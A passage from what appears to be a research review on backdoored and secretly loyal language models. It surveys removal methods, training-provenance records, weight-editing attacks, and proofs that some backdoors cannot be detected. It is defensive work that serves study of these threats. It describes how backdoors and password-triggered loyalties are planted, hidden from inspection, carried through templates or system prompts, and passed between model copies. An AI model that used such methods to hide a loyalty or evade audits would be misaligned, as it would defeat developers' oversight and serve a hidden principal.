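| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning half of the add-on | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Planting and removing a decoy | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

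BEEAR nearly eliminated the random-string backdoor, but it also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6. Pruning did badly, though the version tested removed the smallest weights rather than the units that were least active on clean inputs.

### Decoy passwords

The decoy method in the table resembles a proposal in Forethought's January 2026 note. In it, Davidson considered a defender who trains the model last, after the attacker has planted an unknown password. The defender plants perhaps ten more passwords that trigger bad behaviour, then trains the model to ignore them, hoping that it will also ignore the attacker's.

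Iwahana and colleagues tested this with a single decoy. They took models that already had a backdoor and trained them to comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", then to refuse those same requests. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the success rate of the unknown backdoors fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Helpfulness hardly changed in two of the models and fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in the third. The method seems to work because different triggers for the same payload change the model's activity in similar ways. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also reports success with a method that merges the two backdoors into one internal representation, then trains the model to break it.

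The decoy has to make the model behave much as the unknown backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues used a decoy that made the model insult the user, it did not reliably remove a backdoor that switched off refusals. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does might have to plant a decoy for every likely behaviour. The researchers did not test the method against backdoors designed to resist it.

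Bouger and colleagues examined the same limit by planting eight backdoors in each model and training it to ignore one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that produced fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", remained almost intact when the other kinds were removed. Removing one backdoor also disabled another when both removals changed the model's activity in much the same way. Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases.

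### Using decoys to locate the backdoor

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, November 2026) reports on three methods for disarming backdoors before anything triggers them. In some tests, the backdoors' success rates fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. Li and Kim's method is for the hardest case, in which the defender has neither the trigger nor a clean copy.

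Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different decoy in each. For every copy, they also train a twin on the same clean data without the decoy, then subtract its weights:

Δᵢ = θᵢ (with decoy) − θᵢ (without decoy)

Subtracting the twin removes the effect of the clean data. Changes that recur across the pairs point to the parts of the model that connect triggers with behaviours in general. Li and Kim remove or reset those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tune it lightly to restore its fluency. They report that this eliminates backdoors that change the tone of answers, cause refusals or insert malicious code. However, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), who developed a competing method, say in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that the effectiveness of Li and Kim's method varies between models and attacks.

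Antipov also describes a method that steers malicious behaviour into a spare module during training, which the developer switches off before deployment. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also reports removing a backdoor on at least 99.9% of test prompts, in add-ons trained in a form that makes their parts easier to separate. Methods like these suit a developer who has to train on untrusted data, but they don't help someone who receives a finished model.

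### A master password

Davidson's other proposal is to leave the unknown password in the model but try to make it useless. The defender trains in ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour and one master password that overrides them all. The defender then puts the master password in the model's context in every deployment, hoping it also overrides the attacker's password.

None of these studies tested this. The most similar defence may be one from 2025 by Zhao and colleagues, which Bouger and colleagues describe as neutralising backdoors by associating triggers with safe behaviour. Teaching a model a master password might be easier than teaching it to forget, because it only has to learn one rule. But Davidson worries about an insider who puts the attacker's password into the system prompt, and an insider with that access might also be able to remove the master password.

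### Steering the model as it runs

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen direction v to the model's activity while it works:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Removing it alters a model's weights, so a backdoor would be easy to hide among the changes.

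The researchers built the steering direction v from the six questions Anthropic had used in its work on probes for sleeper agents. Steering along v worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. This suggests that a direction can distinguish triggered prompts from others without controlling what the model does next. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) reports more success with directions derived by comparing pairs of prompts, so the failure may not extend to every way of choosing v.

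*Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Bouger and colleagues may also have missed such damage, because they used multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU to conclude that removal left the models' abilities intact. Iwahana and colleagues have better evidence because they had a model grade written answers.

When the defender does know the trigger, a permanent edit can be precise. Kim and colleagues find the direction b that separates the model's activity on triggered and ordinary answers, then change the weights so that the model can no longer write along it. They found that b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it makes the model more willing to help with harm. Their method therefore takes u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions, and changes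 each weight matrix W to:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This method removes all of the matrix's output along b without changing its output along the refusal directions. Attacks succeeded less often on average against it than against the other defences compared, and backdoors that insert malicious code had a 0% success rate.

### Gone or only suppressed?

A success rate of zero doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Fu and Gao developed an edit that cut the backdoor's success rate in their small Qwen model from 70% to 0% on 1,000 test prompts. They then trained the edited model on five poisoned examples. After one pass through them, the backdoor worked every time, while a clean model given the same training showed no sign of it until the second pass.

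Other treatments did little better. Another method by Li and Kim deletes the main directions of change from a LoRA add-on. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) relies on a trusted base model and the finding that backdoored add-ons distort that model's refusal directions. After one pass, the backdoor worked at least 92% of the time in models treated with either method. Fu and Gao also designed a stronger edit that removes more directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless add-on. With this edit, the backdoor worked 0% of the time after one pass, 25% after two and 100% after three.

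The practical danger is smaller than these figures suggest, because an attacker who can retrain the model on poisoned data could plant a new backdoor. Fu and Gao's attacker saves only one pass through five examples by restoring the old one. But the faster relearning shows that most of these treatments leave some trace of the backdoor in the model. Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern in methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge, most of which seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

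Both the ordinary success rate and the relearning test require the trigger, which a defender doesn't have when the backdoor is unknown. Searching the treated model again is a poor substitute, because *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, found no technique that reliably detected backdoors. A defender could instead plant ten varied decoy backdoors, train out five and check whether the other five also stop working. This would measure how far the removal generalises, but only to the kinds of backdoor the defender thought to plant.

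### Removing a loyalty

None of these removal studies used a model organism with a secret loyalty. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports success against "triggerless" backdoors, but this result may not apply to a continuous loyalty. In this literature, "triggerless" usually means that the attacker adds no special string to the input, not that the model decides for itself when to act.

Decoys are the most promising of these methods for a password-triggered loyalty, because the defender doesn't need the password. The decoy would probably have to instil a loyalty too, since removing one backdoor mainly removes others with similar payloads. That would be more work than Iwahana and colleagues' decoy, which took 200 examples. Even then, removing loyalty to one politician might not affect loyalty to another. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, studied a backdoor favouring Israel that did not depend on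 the features that controlled their other backdoors.

Pruning seems unsuited to a continuous loyalty, because the parts of the network that detect opportunities to act on it may be active on ordinary inputs. But clean retraining could work better against such a loyalty than against a backdoor, because the loyalty affects some ordinary answers and training on impartial ones would directly counteract it. This would fail if the model detected that it was being trained and behaved impartially throughout, or if the training data never included the situations in which it would act on the loyalty.

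It is also less clear what removing a loyalty would mean. The treated model still has to know who the principal is and what the principal wants, so removal should not delete that knowledge. Lamerton and Roger's definition of a narrow loyalty suggests that removal succeeds if the treated model is no more likely than the original to favour the principal under any condition. Nobody can test every condition, and an average over those tested could mislead. If a treatment eliminated favouritism in nine kinds of task out of ten, the average would look good, but the remaining kind might be an important one, such as training the next model. A defender should look at the worst result as well as the average.

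To check for remaining loyalty, a defender could run the relearning test on the treated model, using limited-parameter fine-tuning, the method described earlier for exposing hidden behaviours. If the model learned open loyalty to a candidate principal faster than a control did, some of the original loyalty might remain. The test needs no password, but it does need the right candidate and a good control, and nobody in these studies has tried it on a loyalty.

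A developer who still doubts the model could replace it, but should not train the replacement on the original model's answers. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) points out that unwanted traits can pass to the new model this way, even when the data is filtered. A developer who knows when the attack took place can avoid this problem by returning to a checkpoint saved before it.

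## What can records of how a model was trained establish?

Returning to a clean checkpoint helps only a developer who kept one and can tell when the tampering happened. Both depend on provenance, a verifiable record of where a model's data and weights came from and what people did to them. Checking this record doesn't require guessing a trigger, a payload or a principal. If 50 documents entered the training data without approval, the developer should investigate them whether they teach the model to write insecure code or to serve a politician. However, even a perfectly kept record doesn't show whether the data was harmless.

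### How a hash chain exposes an inserted batch

The fingerprints that expose a swapped weight file work for training data too. A hash function computes them, and a developer can hash each batch of data together with the previous fingerprint:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, batch i)

Each fingerprint in this chain depends on all the batches before it. In a toy version, each batch is a number, and each new fingerprint is the last two digits of 7 × (previous fingerprint) + (batch number). The chain starts at 10, and the approved batches are 25, 48 and 63. An attacker then inserts batch 52 after batch 25.

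| | After batch 25 | After inserted batch 52 | After batch 48 | After batch 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data | 95 | – | 13 | 54 |
| Data with the insertion | 95 | 17 | 67 | 32 |

The final fingerprints differ, so the defender knows that something changed, and the first mismatch shows where. The toy rule is easy to defeat because a batch numbered 30 in the same place would leave every later value unchanged. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute batch that leaves the later values unchanged.

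An attacker who controls the log could still recompute the whole chain, so the defender has to keep a copy of the fingerprints out of the attacker's reach. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes entering the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log, where old entries can't be changed, before training starts. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, regular re-hashing, and approval by several people for any change to a dataset. They also recommend logging every filter the developer applies, the web address and date of each page, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. Recording the model matters because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs.

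A developer can't log all of a model's training data in advance, because in some methods, such as reinforcement learning, the model produces much of that data during training. In Forethought's January 2026 note, Davidson worries that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could tailor innocent-looking data to it. He suggests using data generated midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its source.

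### Signing models and datasets

A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who approved the original. To show who approved it, the publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, lets users confirm that nobody altered a package on its way to them. The same approach works for datasets and models, and *Sentry* recommends checks at every step of the pipeline because attackers can target any step.

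The Open Source Security Foundation already has a specification for signing models, and the CycloneDX standard includes a machine-learning bill of materials, which describes a model and its datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a July 2025 announcement that NVIDIA uses the foundation's specification to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

A signature covers only the exact file the publisher signed. Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The copy has a different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but the user would then have to trust that person as well as the publisher.

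Other files in a release can also change what the model does, such as the template that wraps a user's message before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which publishers often leave unsigned. The attack fails if the defender signs the whole release and checks it when the model runs.

This gap is particularly dangerous when a password triggers the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the password. An altered prompt or template would then switch the loyalty on in every conversation, even though the weights passed every check.

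Companies also have to protect models after release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the weights in use against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to approve each deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the approved one. Signatures become hard to manage when developers, regulators and others must each vouch for a model separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current methods become combinatorially more complex as parties are added.

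### Connecting the data to the weights

A data log and a signed weight file can both be genuine even if the model wasn't trained on the logged data. An insider could log clean data, train on something else and sign the result. *LSRI* proposes attaching signed details of the datasets, their processing and the fine-tuning to the final checkpoint, but this still relies on the signer to tell the truth. In 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* found that existing approaches had no efficient cryptographic way to link records of the data to the resulting model.

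Proofs of training try to establish this link. The most direct kind repeats part of the training. In its simplest form, one training step changes the weights θ like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ, Bₜ)

Here Bₜ is the batch of data, L is the model's error on it, η is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest. A verifier who has the recorded batch and the weights from before the step can compute the weights after it. If the computed weights don't match the saved ones, the developer used different data or changed the weights in some other way.

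Large training runs rarely give exactly the same result twice, partly because the same sum can round differently when many chips share the work. The verifier therefore has to accept small mismatches, which an attacker might exploit. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that auditors can replicate exactly.

Repeating the whole run would cost about as much as the original, so the verifier would probably check a sample. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random. The chance of catching an attacker who tampered with one segment is 5%. The chance rises to about 64% if the attacker tampered with 20. Spot checks are therefore more likely to catch poison spread through a run than a single brief intervention.

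Storage is another obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne say that full provenance would require a snapshot at every training step, which they expect to create major storage bottlenecks. In another context, they imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot would take up 10 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would need a million terabytes for the weights alone. The training data would take about 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. The developer could keep all the data and every thousandth snapshot, which would need about 1,400 terabytes, and store only hashes of the other snapshots. But a verifier could use those hashes only if rerunning the training produced exactly the same weights, because any rounding difference changes a hash.

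Cryptography may remove the need to repeat the training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several recent methods that would let a developer prove facts about a model's training while keeping the data private. *ZKPROV* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider sends a proof with the model's answer, and the user can check that the answer came from a model trained on data that a trusted authority authenticated. To rule out poisoning, though, a defender needs to know that the model trained on the approved data and nothing else.

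### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from something the model wrote and looking for the training examples responsible. One approach follows from the training formula. A step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which changes the model's error on an output y by about −η∇L(y)·∇L(z). Adding this up over saved checkpoints, with the sign reversed, gives a score:

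influence of z on y ≈ Σ over checkpoints of η · ∇L(y) · ∇L(z)

A high score means that training on z made y more likely. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for the output is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 before multiplying by η, and one with gradient (−1, 2) scores 0, so the defender would look at the first example.

The scores depend on an example's effect on the model, not on its wording, so attribution could in principle find poisoned examples that look innocent to a reader. But the method needs a suspicious output to start from, and a defender who hasn't found the trigger may not have one. Calculating a gradient for every example in a large dataset also takes a lot of compute.

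Attribution is most useful once someone has caught the model misbehaving. A developer who finds the model writing insecure code could trace the behaviour to a group of documents, use the provenance record to see who supplied them, and examine everything else from that supplier. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the data behind a known behaviour as an open problem, but they think it may be easier than filtering for every possible attack, because relatively few behaviours would be catastrophic.

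Attribution would probably be less precise for a loyalty. An answer that favours a politician could be partly due to thousands of ordinary articles about that politician. The defender could instead look for examples that made the model favour this politician more than a comparable one, but innocent news coverage might also have that effect.

Even without attribution, saved training data can help an audit, as it did in Anthropic's auditing game.

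### Plans A, B and C

Davidson's note describes three situations a company might be in, which he calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |
| Prevents swaps of the deployed weights or prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What a defender can do | Filter the data, and use the saved data in audits | Audit the finished model, try to remove or override hidden behaviour, and limit harm in use | Audit a model that an attacker can later replace |

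In Plan A, an attacker has to get poisoned data past the filters and into a permanent record that auditors can search later. Davidson thinks this gives the defender a strong advantage, but he wants researchers to test the defence against attackers who can study the filters or the partly trained model. If those attackers succeeded, the company could restrict who knows how the filters work.

In Plan B, the defender depends on methods for examining and treating finished models. Davidson suggests giving defenders other advantages to compensate, such as more computing power than the attacker or the right to make the last changes to the model. He doubts this will be enough and regards Plan B as a temporary measure while companies build a data record.

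Plan C is more a problem for security staff than for machine-learning researchers. Even a flawless audit is irrelevant if someone replaces the model afterwards. Davidson thinks research can help here mainly by building alarming demonstrations that push companies towards Plan A or B. He would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were in Plan C. He gave no evidence, and the companies' practices may have changed since. Signing published models, as NVIDIA does, protects customers from altered copies, but it doesn't show how well a company guards the models it uses internally or whether it records its training data.

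Davidson also thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because highly capable AI could do much of the engineering. This is plausible only if the AI is trustworthy, because a secretly loyal model that helped build the data record could leave gaps in it. Companies would therefore be safer building the record before they depend on AI to do it.

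### Edited weights leave the data record clean

In November 2026, Microsoft published work on attacks through data and weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant backdoors without poisoned data, by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. An AI coding agent had discovered the central idea of this second attack in February.

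In an 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases, and the command never appeared in the harmless cases tested. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 51% to 84% of the time, and the edited model performed much like the original on mathematics and computer tasks. Zeng and colleagues measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions and did not let triggered agents run freely. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

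A company could keep a perfect record of its training data and still miss an attack in which someone edits the model's weights after training, because the data would be clean. The company also needs an unbroken record of the weights from the last training step to the model in use. If someone edits the weights before the company signs them, the signature will match the edited version.

Ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the edits, which weakens Banerjee and Aarne's case for giving this route a low priority. But the edits left traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues asked two frontier models to inspect edited and clean models without an original for comparison, and also built a statistical detector to find neurons with unusual weights.

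| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on nearly all the clean models, so it could flag models but not clear them. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models but also 47 edited ones. The statistical detector had learned from the same kind of edit, all made to the same three base models, so it might do worse on a different kind.

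A false-positive rate of 10% is also too high for a public library of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had been edited, the detector would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 970. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

When the model should be identical to the original, comparing hashes is enough. When someone has legitimately fine-tuned it, the defender must examine how the weights changed. Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes many weights, while their edits make large changes to a few. The comparison works only if the model came from the base its publisher names. *Open Technical Problems* describes forensic methods that can reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, which could help check the model's origin.

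These results don't apply directly to secret loyalties. The planted backdoors produced short, fixed commands, and Zeng and colleagues did not try to instil a loyalty. An attacker who instilled one by fine-tuning would change many weights, as an honest developer does, so the pattern that reveals a small edit would be missing. A hash check would still detect the change if the attacker made it after the company had recorded the approved weights.

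### When the record is accurate and the data is bad

Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that describe a model's origins, earlier versions and fine-tuning. They also point out that a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. An authorised insider can approve and sign poisoned data, and every later signature check will succeed. Recorded data can also be poisoned yet look innocent, as it did in Phantom Transfer.

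Requiring several signatures forces an insider to deceive or recruit colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them, in case an insider has weakened or replaced a filter. Even when these measures fail, a record of who approved what may deter an insider who expects someone to discover the attack eventually.

Executives are harder to guard against, because the people who must approve a change may work for the executive it benefits. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to the training pipeline, including for executives. Keeping a copy of the log with an outside organisation would also make it harder for a company's leaders to rewrite the log, although they could still add bad training data openly and call it routine.

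The agenda also warns that an attacker may split poisoned data between pre-training and post-training so that neither part looks suspicious on its own. A complete record lets an auditor examine both parts together, which a filter working on one stage can't do, but the auditor still has to recognise what the combination would teach the model. Attackers can also compromise the models that developers use as monitors.

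### Does a loyalty have to pass through training?

Davidson thinks poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders have better tools against AIs than against human sleeper agents, who can write private notes and pass information through dead drops.

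A new model doesn't automatically share its predecessor's goals. If it ends up with the same loyalty, something must have carried it over, such as training data, the scores given to the model's answers, or the weights. The developer can record all of these, so watching the training pipeline may help detect a loyalty being passed to later models.

The argument applies to a model that the developer trains once and deploys unchanged, but not in the same way to one that keeps learning from its users, because every conversation could then be training data.

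A password-triggered loyalty can also spread for a while without any training. Davidson describes an insider who puts the password into a shared code base or system prompt. Copies of the model that see the password then pass it on to other copies. The training record would contain no sign of this until those copies started to tamper with the next model. To catch them earlier, the company would have to record and monitor the messages between its running models.

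A loyalty must pass through the pipeline, but it can still be hard to see there. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty on through the synthetic data it writes. If a loyal model wrote a tenth of the 100 trillion tokens in their imagined training set, the log would correctly list it as the source of those 10 trillion tokens but wouldn't show which of them, if any, carried the loyalty. The model might also grade answers, write training code or choose which data to keep, and it could slightly bias each of these jobs without breaking a rule.

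Training records become much more useful once someone finds a secret loyalty in one model. Suppose a company discovers that its third model had one. Its records show that this model wrote training data for the fourth and graded answers for the fifth, and that the fourth wrote training data for the sixth. The company should then distrust the fourth, fifth and sixth models, even though the sixth is linked to the third only through the fourth. A seventh model with no recorded link to any of them could stay in use while the company investigates. Without these records, the company would have to suspect every model it had built since the third.

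## Is there a limit to what any inspection can find?

A defender without such records has only the finished model to inspect. Better tools will probably catch more hidden behaviours. But cryptographers have proved that in some kinds of model an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection would find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### What "undetectable" means

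*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable only if no efficient algorithm, including any not yet invented, can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This standard is much higher than the one researchers often use, which is that a few named detectors missed the backdoor. A backdoor can meet the higher standard against black-box methods only, or against white-box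 methods too.

Their black-box proof covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. The white-box proof covers just two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights, and neither is much like a language model. The attacker trains on honest data in the prescribed way and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, tightly connected group planted in a large random network.

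### A lock that anyone can examine

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, like those on published model files. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. In this construction, the backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid signature. The model contains the key for checking signatures but not the private key the attacker uses to make them.

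A trigger scanner can't extract the attacker's key from such a model because the key isn't in it. Even a defender who reads every weight can't find an input that activates the backdoor. The signature also depends on the rest of the input, so catching one triggered input doesn't help the defender make another. But a defender with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which is why this proof gives only black-box undetectability.

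Nobody can efficiently detect the white-box backdoors in advance, but the attacker activates them by making the same change to every input. Anyone who learns that change from one example can therefore reuse it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, never changes it. Retraining on clean data would then do nothing, although a defender would notice that the weights hadn't changed.

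One proposed defence is to neutralise backdoors without finding them, by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes to the input, and an attacker who knows about the defence can make a larger one. Provenance records are another way to defend against backdoors that inspection can't find, but they have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data.

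### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand how, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation, which makes it impossible to tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

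For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that the attacker can hide a code in an ordinary-looking prompt. They do not prove that someone who sees triggered prompts could not make new ones. The work is entirely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation is still impractical. A customer could also refuse obfuscated models, since the proof shows only that a backdoored model can be hidden among others that developers have scrambled in the same way.

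Two papers from May 2026 turned to image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid a backdoor under random noise added to a trained model's weights. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

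The experiments also tested three network designs on three image datasets. The trigger's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6% across the combinations. The score for each of three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, was the share of backdoored models it flagged minus the share of clean models it flagged. A perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0. The average score was 0.12.

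The proof describes what happens as a network's layers become wider and wider, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a network of a particular size. In these tests, the backdoored models based on the ResNet-18 design were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the originals. The noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A defender who knew how accurate the model should be could probably have caught many of these backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test.

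Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the comparison because ordinary training wouldn't produce a clean model with added noise. A defender who had the original model's hash would reject both versions without needing to tell them apart.

Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors along directions a trained network already uses to separate classes. They conjecture that nobody can practically detect these backdoors without a clean copy of the model, but they have no proof. In 16 combinations of network, dataset and target, the detector Neural Cleanse never reliably identified the target label. The trigger usually still worked after pruning, clipping extreme weights or adding noise, though its success rate fell to 35% in one case. The trigger also fooled the clean models, 96% of the time in one combination, so some of these backdoors added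 little for a detector to find. Neither paper tested language models.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task for the defender, who has the weights and must judge one input at a time as it arrives. The researchers, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a source of inputs.
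2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer to the trigger and to at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes/no answers.

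The winning method trains fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers and has them vote on the new input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 answers will contain no affected input about 82% of the time. Most of the fresh models therefore never learn the backdoor, and their vote exposes the suspect model's odd answer. If d is 1,000, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

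A network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and the exact method would take too long to be practical.

A defender with realistic computing power can still protect any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions and the same strong form of obfuscation exist.

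Defence can sometimes be much easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes/no questions, and an attacker who wants to change the tree's answer for one rare input needs a long series to single it out. The defender can therefore look for the attack by counting the questions. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions. A similar check for neural networks would be valuable, but Christiano and colleagues had few examples of defences that work this way.

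The guarantees require a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker chose it, either model could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one had been altered. A random password meets this condition, but a narrow loyalty does not, because its attacker chooses the situation that matters to the principal.

### What an attacker can do with data alone

What an inspection can find also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with the inputs. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training.

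Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on one secret position, and the other on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the first rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93%. Neither did better than chance on the second rule.

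This result helps a defender only if they already have a representative set of triggers, which defenders usually lack. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, control the randomness of training or use a secret key to design the training inputs. But it suggests that an insider is better placed to build a cryptographic lock than an outsider who publishes poisoned pages.

### A loyalty behind a password

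These theorems concern how a hidden behaviour is triggered, so they are also relevant to password-triggered loyalties. In the language-model construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, the hidden code passes control to an entire second model. That model could be loyal to a politician instead of writing insecure code. In principle, an attacker could therefore hide a password-triggered loyalty from every efficient inspection until someone used the password.

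Random testing is a poor substitute for inspection. If a share p of prompts meets the activation condition, the chance that n random tests include at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million meets the condition, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. Reaching 95% would take about 3 million tests, and the auditor would still have to recognise the loyal answer.

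A backdoor's trigger is far more likely to come up in real use than in testing. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would meet a one-in-a-million condition about 100 times a day, so monitoring might catch what the tests missed. If the trigger is a password, however, monitoring has nothing to catch until someone who knows the password uses it.

### A loyalty that acts on ordinary inputs

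Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be undetectable in this sense only if the inputs that activate it are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. A continuous loyalty that affects ordinary answers can't meet that condition, and an auditor can in principle measure the favouritism directly. The voting defence wouldn't work against it, because the fresh models would learn the loyalty from the suspect model's answers.

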